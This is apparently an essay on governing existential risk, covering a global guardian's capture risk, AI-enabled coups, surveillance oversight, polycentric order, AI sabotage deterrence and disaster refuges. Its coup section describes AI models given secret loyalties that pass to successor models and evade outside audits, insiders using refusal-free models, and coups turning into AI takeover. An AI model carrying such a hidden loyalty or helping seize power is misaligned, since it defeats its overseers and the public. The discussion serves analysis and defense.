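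Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis supplies much of the case for a guardian, lists several dangers. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, political progress might end for good, because the rulers might never let anyone try a potentially better alternative. Even if nobody captured it, a government so remote from its people might seem illegitimate, become rigid or drift away from the public interest. Bostrom doesn't judge whether these dangers outweigh the protection. He also notes that one dominant superpower imposing the safeguards on everyone else would satisfy his hypothesis, so a guardian could satisfy it without being a good one.

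The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Emigration lets some victims of a bad national government escape and gives its rulers a reason to behave better.

### Why a world tyranny could last

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the great totalitarian regimes fell quickly by their nature or by luck. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts from his essay on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that such regimes depend on finding successors who still believe in the system. A regime with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut out every outside influence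 without falling behind.

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a chance of less than 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, guesses that even after a world government had formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

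All these numbers are guesses, but the ratio between Caplan's is useful. He thinks merging all countries into one would make lasting tyranny 250 times more likely than keeping them separate. He warns on Econlib (2008) that people who want the world to unite against catastrophe should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". The answer depends on how large the other threats are. Of all the dangers in the book that contains his essay, only nuclear war gave him pause, and a reader who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six for the century would weigh unification differently.

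### When a guardian is worth the risk

Suppose that without a guardian, the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year. Civilization then has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Now suppose a guardian cuts that risk to 0.01% a year but adds a 0.05% annual chance that someone captures it and rules forever. The two risks add up to 0.06% a year, so civilization has a 55% chance of escaping both for 1,000 years.

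The guardian improves on these figures, but it is now the main source of danger, because the chance of capture is 38% and the chance of catastrophe is only 7.5%. Civilization would be better off without a guardian if the risk of capture were above 0.09% a year, or if setting one up carried a one-time risk of more than about a third, for example from a war between its supporters and opponents.

Now suppose that people can undo a capture, and that this takes 50 years on average. Let h be the yearly risk of catastrophe, c the yearly risk of capture and r the yearly chance of undoing a capture, which is 1/50. If h stays the same under the captors, the chance of being both alive and free after t years is

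e^(−ht) × (r + c e^(−(r+c)t)) / (r + c)

After 1,000 years this comes to 88%, compared with 55% when capture is permanent. The chance of at least one capture is still 38%, and the people who lived through it might suffer terribly. But a tyranny that ends leaves humanity's long-term potential intact, so it is not an existential catastrophe. If the captors neglected their duties, so that the risk of catastrophe went back to 0.1% a year while they ruled, the figure would still be 87%.

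The table shows how the chance of survival with a guardian depends on the risk of capture and the time needed to undo it. A guardian improves the odds only if that chance is above 37%, the chance of survival without one.

| Average time to undo a capture | Alive and free after 1,000 years, if capture risk is 0.05% a year | The same, if capture risk is 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 12% |
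| 500 years | 74% | 46% |
| 50 years | 88% | 82% |

Quadrupling the risk of capture turns the guardian from a good bet into a terrible one if capture is permanent, but worsens the result by only six percentage points if people can undo the capture in 50 years. A designer who has to choose between making capture somewhat rarer and making it reversible should therefore usually make it reversible.

War, resistance and failed succession have typically ended totalitarian states, as 80,000 Hours observes. A guardian that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemy, and its surveillance would make resistance much harder. AI could also solve the succession problem by letting a ruler keep replacing officials with copies of a loyal model. Fifty years may therefore not be too pessimistic, even though Hitler's regime fell quickly, and without deliberate safeguards the top row of the table may be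 the realistic one.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Most attempts to seize power need many people to cooperate, so they can fail if enough people refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners confined President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. Davidson discusses the paper on the AXRP podcast, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

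The simplest danger is that AI systems loyal to a president or general replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A developer, or someone who tampers with the training, could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally but serves one person. The armed forces might then deploy it widely without knowing, and if it helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. The head of a leading AI project might have the equivalent of a huge expert staff working in secret on cyberattacks, weapons and political strategy, while opponents had only older models.

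A guardian that relied on AI would be exposed to all of this by design. It would need AI systems to monitor so much activity, those systems would have to follow its orders, and its job might include keeping dangerous capabilities from everyone else.

Davidson and his co-authors propose countermeasures for each problem. Developers and governments should agree on rules that bar AI systems from helping anyone seize power illegitimately, and military systems should obey the law above any individual. Outside experts should audit models for secret loyalties. Several institutions should have access to the best systems, and armed forces should buy from more than one supplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes spreading data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so no single government could monopolize them.

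A rule against obeying illegitimate orders depends on the system's ability to judge what is legitimate. Constitutional crises often begin with both sides claiming to act lawfully, and a leader who controls the legislature or the courts can change the law before giving the order. An army of law-abiding machines would then enforce the new law, whereas the troops in Moscow could refuse to attack a crowd. Developers may also keep test versions of their models without the usual refusals, which insiders could use to evade a rule that binds everyone else. Even so, a military that reliably refused clearly illegal orders would be better than most armies in history, and plotters would at least have to corrupt the law openly before they could use the machines.

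To detect secret loyalties in an AI model, auditors need more access than developers usually grant. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only test a model from the outside mostly missed its hidden loyalty, while checks of the training data turned up suspicious examples. A guardian's auditors would therefore need to see how its AI systems were trained, which is one of the things a security agency would most want to hide.

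A more serious drawback of wider access to powerful systems is that it could give weapons to the apocalyptic residual, though exclusive access makes a coup easier. A compromise is to share the systems among institutions that can check one another, without releasing them to the public. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar recommended a version of this, in which several branches of government have access to the best AI. She also warned that power can concentrate gradually, without a coup. Sharing models among branches would do less to prevent that, because no branch may ever see a clear moment to object.

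Someone who seized power with AI might not have worse values than other people, since they might need technical foresight more than the ruthlessness that past dictators relied on. This is only a weak reason to doubt that a coup by people would be worse than the alternatives, because the ruler would no longer have to answer critics, and any errors in their values could become permanent. The plotters would also have to trust AI systems with nearly everything, with few people left to check them. If those systems had goals of their own, a human coup could easily become an AI takeover.

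### What watchdogs have caught and missed

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews American intelligence surveillance mostly in secret, has repeatedly found agencies breaking its rules. In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking new phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton made the agency ask for the court's approval case by case until it had fixed the problems. In a 2022 opinion, the court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign intelligence database, including a search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its procedures, and its searches for information about Americans fell by more than 90%.

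These corrections worked because judges outside the agencies could withhold permission. But the judges relied heavily on the government to report its own violations. The phone-records violations went on for more than two years before the court heard of them, and the public learned the details only in 2013, after Snowden's leaks. Oversight can also be lost, as it was in January 2025, when President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticized the phone-records program, and left the board without a quorum.

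China's policing system in Xinjiang had no such outside check. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it treated behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and criminally detained another 706. China says it was fighting terrorism and teaching job skills. Judging by these figures, officials seem to have treated a flag as close to a verdict, with few of the second checks that Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon depends on.

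International bodies have not provided the missing check. In August 2022, the UN human rights office reported that the detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report.

The UN Security Council comes closer to a guardian, since it can impose sanctions and authorize force, but each of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, although 13 of the 15 members voted to keep it. Western governments were accusing Russia of buying North Korean weapons in violation of those sanctions. The veto makes it very hard for anyone to take control of the Council, but it also lets a permanent member end monitoring it finds inconvenient.

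### Divided control and narrow powers

A guardian can avoid both capture and stalemate more easily if no single party has a veto. In the earlier example, five parties must all approve an interception and each has a 95% chance of answering in time, so only 77% of legitimate requests succeed. If each party also has an independent 10% chance of being under a plotter's control, the chance that the plotter controls all five is 1 in 100,000. Requiring five approvals out of seven instead raises the success rate to 99.6%, while the chance of capture rises to only about 1 in 5,700.

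The difficult part is keeping the seven parties independent. If they all took advice from the same AI model, and that model had a secret loyalty, it could sway all seven votes, so they would need models from different developers as well as separate staff. The great powers may also refuse to join without a veto, as they did when they founded the United Nations. The only options may then be a guardian that vetoes often keep from acting, or no guardian.

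A narrow mandate limits what anyone could gain by capturing the guardian. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. Neither requires authority over taxes, speech or most crimes. But written limits erode, as the FBI showed when it searched foreign intelligence for information about campaign donors. Limiting what the guardian can physically do is safer. A system that only screens DNA orders would be hard to use for finding dissidents, unlike a camera on every person, whatever the camera's legal purpose. However, a guardian with such narrow equipment may miss a danger that nobody anticipated.

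Public audits would make abuses harder to hide. The guardian could publish how often it intervened, how many of its alarms were false and how often it broke its own rules. It could also release the details of each case once they were no longer dangerous. Auditors need their own funding, a legal right to see everything, and protection from dismissal by the people they audit.

Rotating officials would give plotters less time to build networks, though each new group would have to learn the job. Rotation is much less useful if the AI systems stay in place, because any secret loyalty in those systems would outlast every change of staff. The guardian would also have to replace its models from time to time with ones that the old models had not helped to train.

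### Expiry dates

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that any new institution with this much power should be temporary, with a clause that ends it unless its members reauthorize it. Their model is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought those into force in 1973. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join an organization in which the United States held about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreements limited each member to 40% of the votes.

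An expiry date would directly shorten captures. If a guardian's powers expired every ten years, and its members had a one in five chance of ending a captured guardian each time, the average capture would last about 45 years, slightly better than the bottom row of the table. Even an unreliable expiry clause would therefore be very valuable, provided the members could still refuse renewal and enforce that refusal.

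That condition is harder to meet than it was for satellites. The United States needed partners for Intelsat, because an international call requires a ground station at each end. A country that led a project to build superintelligence might not need its partners after a few years, and could then ignore the expiry date. The other members would need to be able to withhold something the guardian's systems could not run without, such as chips, electricity or cryptographic keys.

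Legislators may also renew powers out of habit. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was used mainly for the NSA's phone-records program. Congress let that provision lapse in 2020, after the NSA had shut the program down.

A guardian whose powers expire all at once could leave the world unprotected, and any member able to block renewal could threaten to do so, as Russia's veto of the North Korea panel illustrates. The powers could expire in stages. If the members failed to agree to renew it, the guardian would lose its power to use force but keep monitoring dangerous materials for another year while they negotiated. Renewal could require a large majority, with no vetoes. The members would also have to keep the means of enforcing the expiry outside the guardian's control,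 since a captured guardian would have strong reason to seize them first.

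## Can a civilization be secure without a single central authority?

Countries that can cut off a guardian's electricity or refuse to renew its powers are themselves centers of power. Some theorists would leave almost all protection to such centers, with no guardian above them. They favor a polycentric order, in which many independent centers of authority constrain and back up one another.

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren brought the idea into political science in 1961, when they defended the way American metropolitan areas were governed. Reformers thought that overlapping cities, counties and water districts were wasteful. The three replied that problems differ in scale, and that independent governments can compete, sign contracts and take disputes to court without a common superior. Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, tested this by studying police forces in the 1970s. Small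 departments around Indianapolis served residents at least as well as the big city force served similar neighborhoods, although crime laboratories worked better when departments shared them.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users ran for generations without a government manager or private owners. Where these arrangements lasted, users usually helped write the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offenses. But a village that overfishes can change its rules after a bad year, and nobody can do that after an existential catastrophe, so her evidence applies best to dangers that give some warning.

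The political scientist Daniel Deudney applies similar thinking to war. His republican security theory, set out in *Bounding Power* (2007), holds that people need protection from both unrestrained neighbors (anarchy) and unrestrained rulers (hierarchy). His alternative is mutual restraint, in which the parties divide power and limit one another's weapons. In the early United States, a central example, the states gave up separate foreign policies but kept their own militias, and the federal army was tiny. That arrangement lasted until the Civil War. Deudney argues that anarchy among distant countries is no longer safe because nuclear weapons let them destroy each other as easily as neighbors once could. He favors deep arms control over a world state.

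Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds a technological program. In *My techno-optimism*, an essay from 2023, he calls it d/acc, where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can mean defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He thinks free societies do best where defense is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, and he wants technology to give everyone a similar advantage. He divides protective technology into four categories:

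| Category | What it protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defense | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of essentials |
| Small-scale physical defense | Pathogens | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber defense | Attackers whom everyone recognizes as attackers | Security chips in phones, cryptographic proofs |
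| Information defense | Deception, where people may disagree about who is deceiving whom | Fact-checks approved by users with opposing politics, prediction markets |

His update, *d/acc* (2025), argues for decentralized protection because a central authority can itself be the danger. He complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. But where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently. His program therefore offers much less against nuclear weapons, which nobody can defend against well.

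### When many centers help

The value of having many centers of authority depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extremes in 1983. On a low island where each family builds its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods, so safety is a weakest-link public good. Keeping pathogens inside laboratories is the same kind of problem. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves everyone, so the defense is a best-shot public good, as is inventing a vaccine.

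Suppose there are 100 centers, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. The last column of the table adds a 0.01% chance that a shared flaw, such as a bug in software they all use, makes every center fail together.

| Disaster happens if | Yearly chance, independent failures only | Yearly chance with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Any one center fails | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| At least three fail | 0.015% | 0.025% |
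| All 100 fail | 1 in 10^300 | 0.01% |

A single center with the same reliability would have a 0.1% chance of disaster. That is far safer than 100 centers if any one failure is fatal, but less safe in the other two cases. If disaster requires every center to fail, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. A hundred governments that relied on the same AI model might therefore be little safer than a handful.

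Centralization does not automatically solve a weakest-link problem. A world government that ran the same 100 laboratories in the same way would still face a 9.5% risk. To reduce it, the government would have to close some laboratories or improve the worst ones, which independent countries can sometimes do too. For example, eradicating smallpox required success in every country. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

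### Protection without a world ruler

Many states can enforce a narrow global ban together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every country eventually joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. No single inspector could have hidden the violation. Detection took years, which was tolerable for CFC-11 but would be too slow for an engineered pathogen.

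Rivals can inspect each other directly. Argentina and Brazil, which had both pursued secretive nuclear programs, created a joint inspection agency in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, so the inspectors are the people with the most reason to be thorough. Overlapping alliances can back such agreements with force, though they can also spread a war, as they did in 1914. They can make some weapons unnecessary too, and American security guarantees have helped Germany and Japan do without nuclear weapons of their own.

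Liability works through courts and insurers instead of inspectors. Buterin would hold users of AI systems responsible for harm, along with the companies that build and deploy them. He also suggests suing the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give companies everywhere a reason to secure their machines. He concedes that such suits would not reach armies.

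Liability also deters too little when a catastrophe could cost more than a firm can pay. A firm with $50 billion in assets that creates a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage causes $100 billion of expected harm, but its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. Insurers face a similar limit, and nobody can collect after extinction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents, to reflect the disaster that might have happened. That would help if smaller accidents come before catastrophes.

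Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. He describes industrial AI chips that would run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed a permission each week. Any of the three could stop every such chip by refusing to sign, and no government could exempt its own army. Giving several bodies this power also makes an accidental halt more likely. If each body failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, the chance of an unintended worldwide halt within a year would be about 14%. Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years.

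### Deterrence among AI powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI powers can restrain one another through fear of sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country that tries to build superintelligence for itself might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Both possibilities give its rivals reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. According to the paper, MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

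Sabotage would escalate in steps, from spying to hidden interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles are probably unnecessary. But a data center above ground cannot withstand them, and they estimate that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff calm, they want countries to explain in advance what would trigger each step, build data centers far from cities, admit inspectors and agree not to fortify their projects. They also suggest jointly controlled off-switches. Separately, Hendrycks and his co-authors would keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, who might ignore such threats.

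Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is harder to see than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond that the case for sabotage is clear when many AI systems develop their successors without people. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which leaves time to respond.

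They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. Nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure must be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test it. But a national blackout is obvious, whereas a company can hand over research to AI systems gradually, without outsiders noticing.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as a dependable ability to retaliate and to identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because its purpose is to stop a project rather than avenge an attack. They compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. This answers the point about retaliation well, but the example is not reassuring, because those efforts escalated from a computer worm to air strikes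 in June 2025, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, argue that losing a project to sabotage leaves a government about as badly off as giving it up, so the government might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the project and force its owner to spend heavily on protection, and they doubt that any state would persist under those conditions. Their reply is a stronger argument that MAIM would delay projects than that it would deter them.

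Better protection for AI projects would make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, rivals would have only missile strikes left to threaten. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues for AI powers to threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure. This would deter the same attacks that countries threaten under MAIM. If countries adopted both policies, retaliation for an attack meant to prevent war could start a war.

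Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. The standoff also becomes harder to maintain as training gets cheaper, because sabotage depends on training needing a data center large enough to target. At best, MAIM gives rivals time and a motive to negotiate inspections.

### Haste, domination and free riding

Fear of retaliation makes a nuclear first strike unattractive, and AI powers may have no equivalent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize V would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike:

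V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the attack disarms the rival. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10%, the prize must be worth 910 to justify attacking. According to the paper, holding back in an AI race gives a country no such safety. The leader dominates if it keeps control of its system, but everyone suffers the same ruin if it loses control. A country that expects somebody else to race therefore faces D whether or not it joins in, so D drops out of the comparison. The threshold then simplifies to I/π, where π is now the chance of keeping control. If that chance is 10%, the prize needs to be worth only 10.

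If rivals would disable nine in ten projects, whoever ran them, the threshold would rise to 100, still far below 910. Sabotage therefore discourages racing less than the fear of retaliation discourages nuclear war. The low threshold depends on each country's belief that another will race, and inspections could weaken that belief.

A plural order can also end because one member outgrows the others. If two economies start equal and grow at 3% and 2% a year, the faster one is a third larger after 30 years. If AI raises those rates to 30% and 20%, it is eleven times as large after the same period. Buterin himself doubts that many rival AI systems would stay in balance. The leading program for running Ethereum's network once had a share of over 70%, which fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. A superintelligent system that kept improving itself might pull ahead before anyone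 could respond.

AI would also increasingly supply the defenses in d/acc. The LessWrong post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* points out that if all the best systems belonged to one coalition, those systems could withhold a crucial defense or build it badly. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that Buterin proposes in a later essay to make the diffusion of technology mandatory. That could slow a leader, but applying it to models that help people build weapons would be reckless.

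Preventing domination can make shared defense harder to fund. For example, a vaccine program might cost $10 billion and be worth $100 billion to the world. A country that receives 15% of the benefit would gain by paying for the program alone. If twenty countries shared the benefit equally, each would receive $5 billion, so none would gain by paying alone and each would prefer that another country paid.

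Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, which tops up donations from a common pool so that a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred gifts of $1 become $10,000, while one gift of $100 stays at $100. He acknowledges that this can become a popularity contest and miss essential work that few people see. In his newer method, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgments to the rest. Both methods need someone to fund the pool, and countries can free ride on that too.

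### A center for a few things only

A network of states could in principle meet Bostrom's conditions for stabilizing a vulnerable world, but its chances differ across his four types of vulnerability. Mutual restraint is best suited to a "safe first strike", in which powerful states gain by attacking early, because a few governments can inspect one another and give up the most tempting weapons. A network of states could also handle some cases of "worse global warming", the combined harm of many small acts, if countries can see each other's violations and punish them through trade. The Montreal Protocol succeeded this way, helped by affordable substitutes, but agreements on carbon dioxide have achieved much less.

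For "surprising strangelets", where well-meaning people misjudge a technology, the outcome depends on who can veto its use. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a fatal experiment. If any of them may proceed alone, the chance that at least one will is 40%. If all ten must agree, the chance falls to about one in ten trillion, though it would be higher in practice because scientists who trust the same theory will not judge independently.

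"Easy nukes", weapons that a small group could make, are the hardest case for a world without a central authority, because one careless country may be enough for disaster. Such a world could cope if the weapons required scarce materials, or if defenses limited the damage from each attack. Otherwise, every country would have to police its own people almost perfectly and let other countries verify this, which amounts to universal surveillance by many governments.

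One compromise is to give a central authority control over a few matters and leave the rest to many separate authorities, but the central authority's role may grow. The American federal government spent roughly 2 or 3% of national income before the First World War and now spends more than 20%, partly because of wars and crises. The role of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has stayed narrow. It has no troops and depends on its members for money. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, but it could not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013.

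The compromise is most likely to last if the center oversees something specific and visible, such as enrichment plants or large data centers, while the members keep the means of force. It is least likely to last if a hidden attacker could kill millions, because every attack or near miss would give people a reason to give the center more power. Defensive technology reduces the pressure to centralize, so d/acc would be useful even to people who want a limited global authority. If a weapon had no good defense and required no scarce ingredient, a plural order would probably have to centralize or fail.

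## How much can resilience, backups and refuges add to prevention?

Prevention can fail whether one authority or many are in charge, so survival also depends on containing the disasters that nobody prevents. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defense. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global, as when health officials contain an outbreak. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who never recover. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is

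p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past the response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance that a danger gets past all three is 0.1%.

Halving any one of the three rates halves the total risk, so cutting e from 5% to 2.5% is worth as much as cutting c from 10% to 5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times a budget could halve each rate. After a large asteroid strikes, for example, hardly anything could keep the damage from becoming global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most other dangers, each layer has some cheap improvements that soon run out, so a large budget should cover all three.

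A one-time improvement in resilience is not enough for the very long term. If refuges permanently halved a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise from 37% to 61%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years would still be below 1%.

### When one cause defeats every layer

The formula is exact only if g and e describe dangers that have already broken through the earlier layers. It is easier to estimate each rate separately from ordinary cases, but multiplying those estimates can be badly misleading. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a common cause, such as a hostile AI system, defeats all three layers together, and that otherwise the ordinary rates apply:

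| Layer | Failure rate in ordinary cases | Failure rate including the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10% | 10.9% |
| Response | 20% | 27% |
| Resilience | 5% | 37% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The total risk is eleven times higher. The failure rate for resilience rises most, because a danger that has already got through two layers is fairly likely to be the one that gets through them all. Halving the ordinary 5% failure rate would now reduce the total risk only from 1.10% to 1.05%.

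A common cause of failure need not be hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. A war between great powers could wreck both. Measures in one layer can also weaken another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions that slow research on a treatment during a pandemic, but they leave such interactions out of their formula.

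### Food without sunlight

A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight for years. Xia et al. (2022) estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, though researchers dispute how much soot such a war would produce. Extinction is much less likely. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Beckstead points out that humans survived the Toba supereruption about 74,000 years ago, and that people today would start with stored grain, livestock and fish.

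The engineer David Denkenberger has argued since 2014 that people could feed nearly everyone through such a disaster with "resilient foods", which need little or no sunlight. Converted paper mills could turn wood into sugar, and factories could grow edible bacteria on natural gas. A 2024 study by Jehn, Denkenberger and others combined a growth model for a red seaweed with climate simulations of nuclear winter. It found that within 9 to 14 months, tropical farms could produce seaweed equivalent to 45% of humanity's food needs, a figure that includes seaweed used for animal feed and biofuel. The main constraint was how fast people could build the farms.

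These methods need functioning factories, ships and trade, all of which a nuclear war would damage. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) also cites research suggesting that deep frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude, which includes nearly all of Europe and the United States. Nobody has tried to expand resilient foods at close to the necessary speed. Beckstead guesses that testing plans to do so would help long-term recovery more than building refuges.

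### Islands that could carry on

Some countries might come through a global catastrophe with their institutions intact. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) proposed ranking islands as refuges. In a follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, they combined 14 global indices into a score from 0 to 1, which compares countries but is not a probability of survival. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

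Islands did relatively well against Covid-19, which supports the ranking. But a pathogen that takes a long time to cause symptoms could arrive before anyone thought to close the border. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson listed the speed of border closure among the factors they had not yet explored. They also left open whether a smaller island, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, would make a better refuge than a whole country.

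Boyd and Wilson later studied which islands could cope with nuclear winter. Jehn and colleagues report that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again came out best. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow plenty of food but lack the manufacturing to sustain an industrial society without trade.

Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents and found no place that can withstand every kind of global catastrophe. Australia ranks highest, but its alliance with the United States makes it a possible nuclear target. The qualities that help also conflict, since remoteness keeps out infection but industry usually depends on imports. New Zealand, for instance, closed its only oil refinery in 2022. The evidence behind the ranking is thin. The reviewers counted how often the literature named a country or described strengths it has, and accepted a factor after a single mention. Boyd is one of the reviewers,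 so the review is only partly independent support for his earlier work.

### Purpose-built refuges

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argues for continuously occupied underground refuges. He borrows the idea of safety barriers from engineering, where each barrier should be enough on its own and should not fail because another did. Such barriers can work against unforeseen dangers.

Each of Jebari's refuges would house about 150 people, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms, fish tanks and supplies for decades. Governments would draft residents by lottery, quarantine them for weeks and replace them every year or so. Because the refuge would always be occupied, it would not have to admit people fleeing a pandemic, who might bring in a pathogen that had spread unnoticed. Jebari compares the cost with that of a missile submarine, about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a refuge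 would cost far less than the $700 billion he roughly estimates for a Moon colony of 80 people. He also wants the location to be a state secret, which would be hard to keep if 1,500 former residents knew it after ten years.

Beckstead doubts that new refuges would add much, because others already exist by accident. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, whose crews of over 100 can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology, and many governments have bunkers. A new refuge is valuable only if its residents survive a catastrophe and can then help civilization recover in a way that nobody outside could.

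Few disasters meet that condition. Some, such as runaway AI, would destroy the refuge too, and others would leave so many survivors that the refuge would hardly matter. Beckstead finds only two cases in which the residents could plausibly be the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and cobalt bombs, hypothetical nuclear weapons designed to spread long-lasting radiation. He thinks that even in these cases, some people outside the refuge would probably survive. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* also says the range of risks "seems to be quite limited", but it draws on his research.

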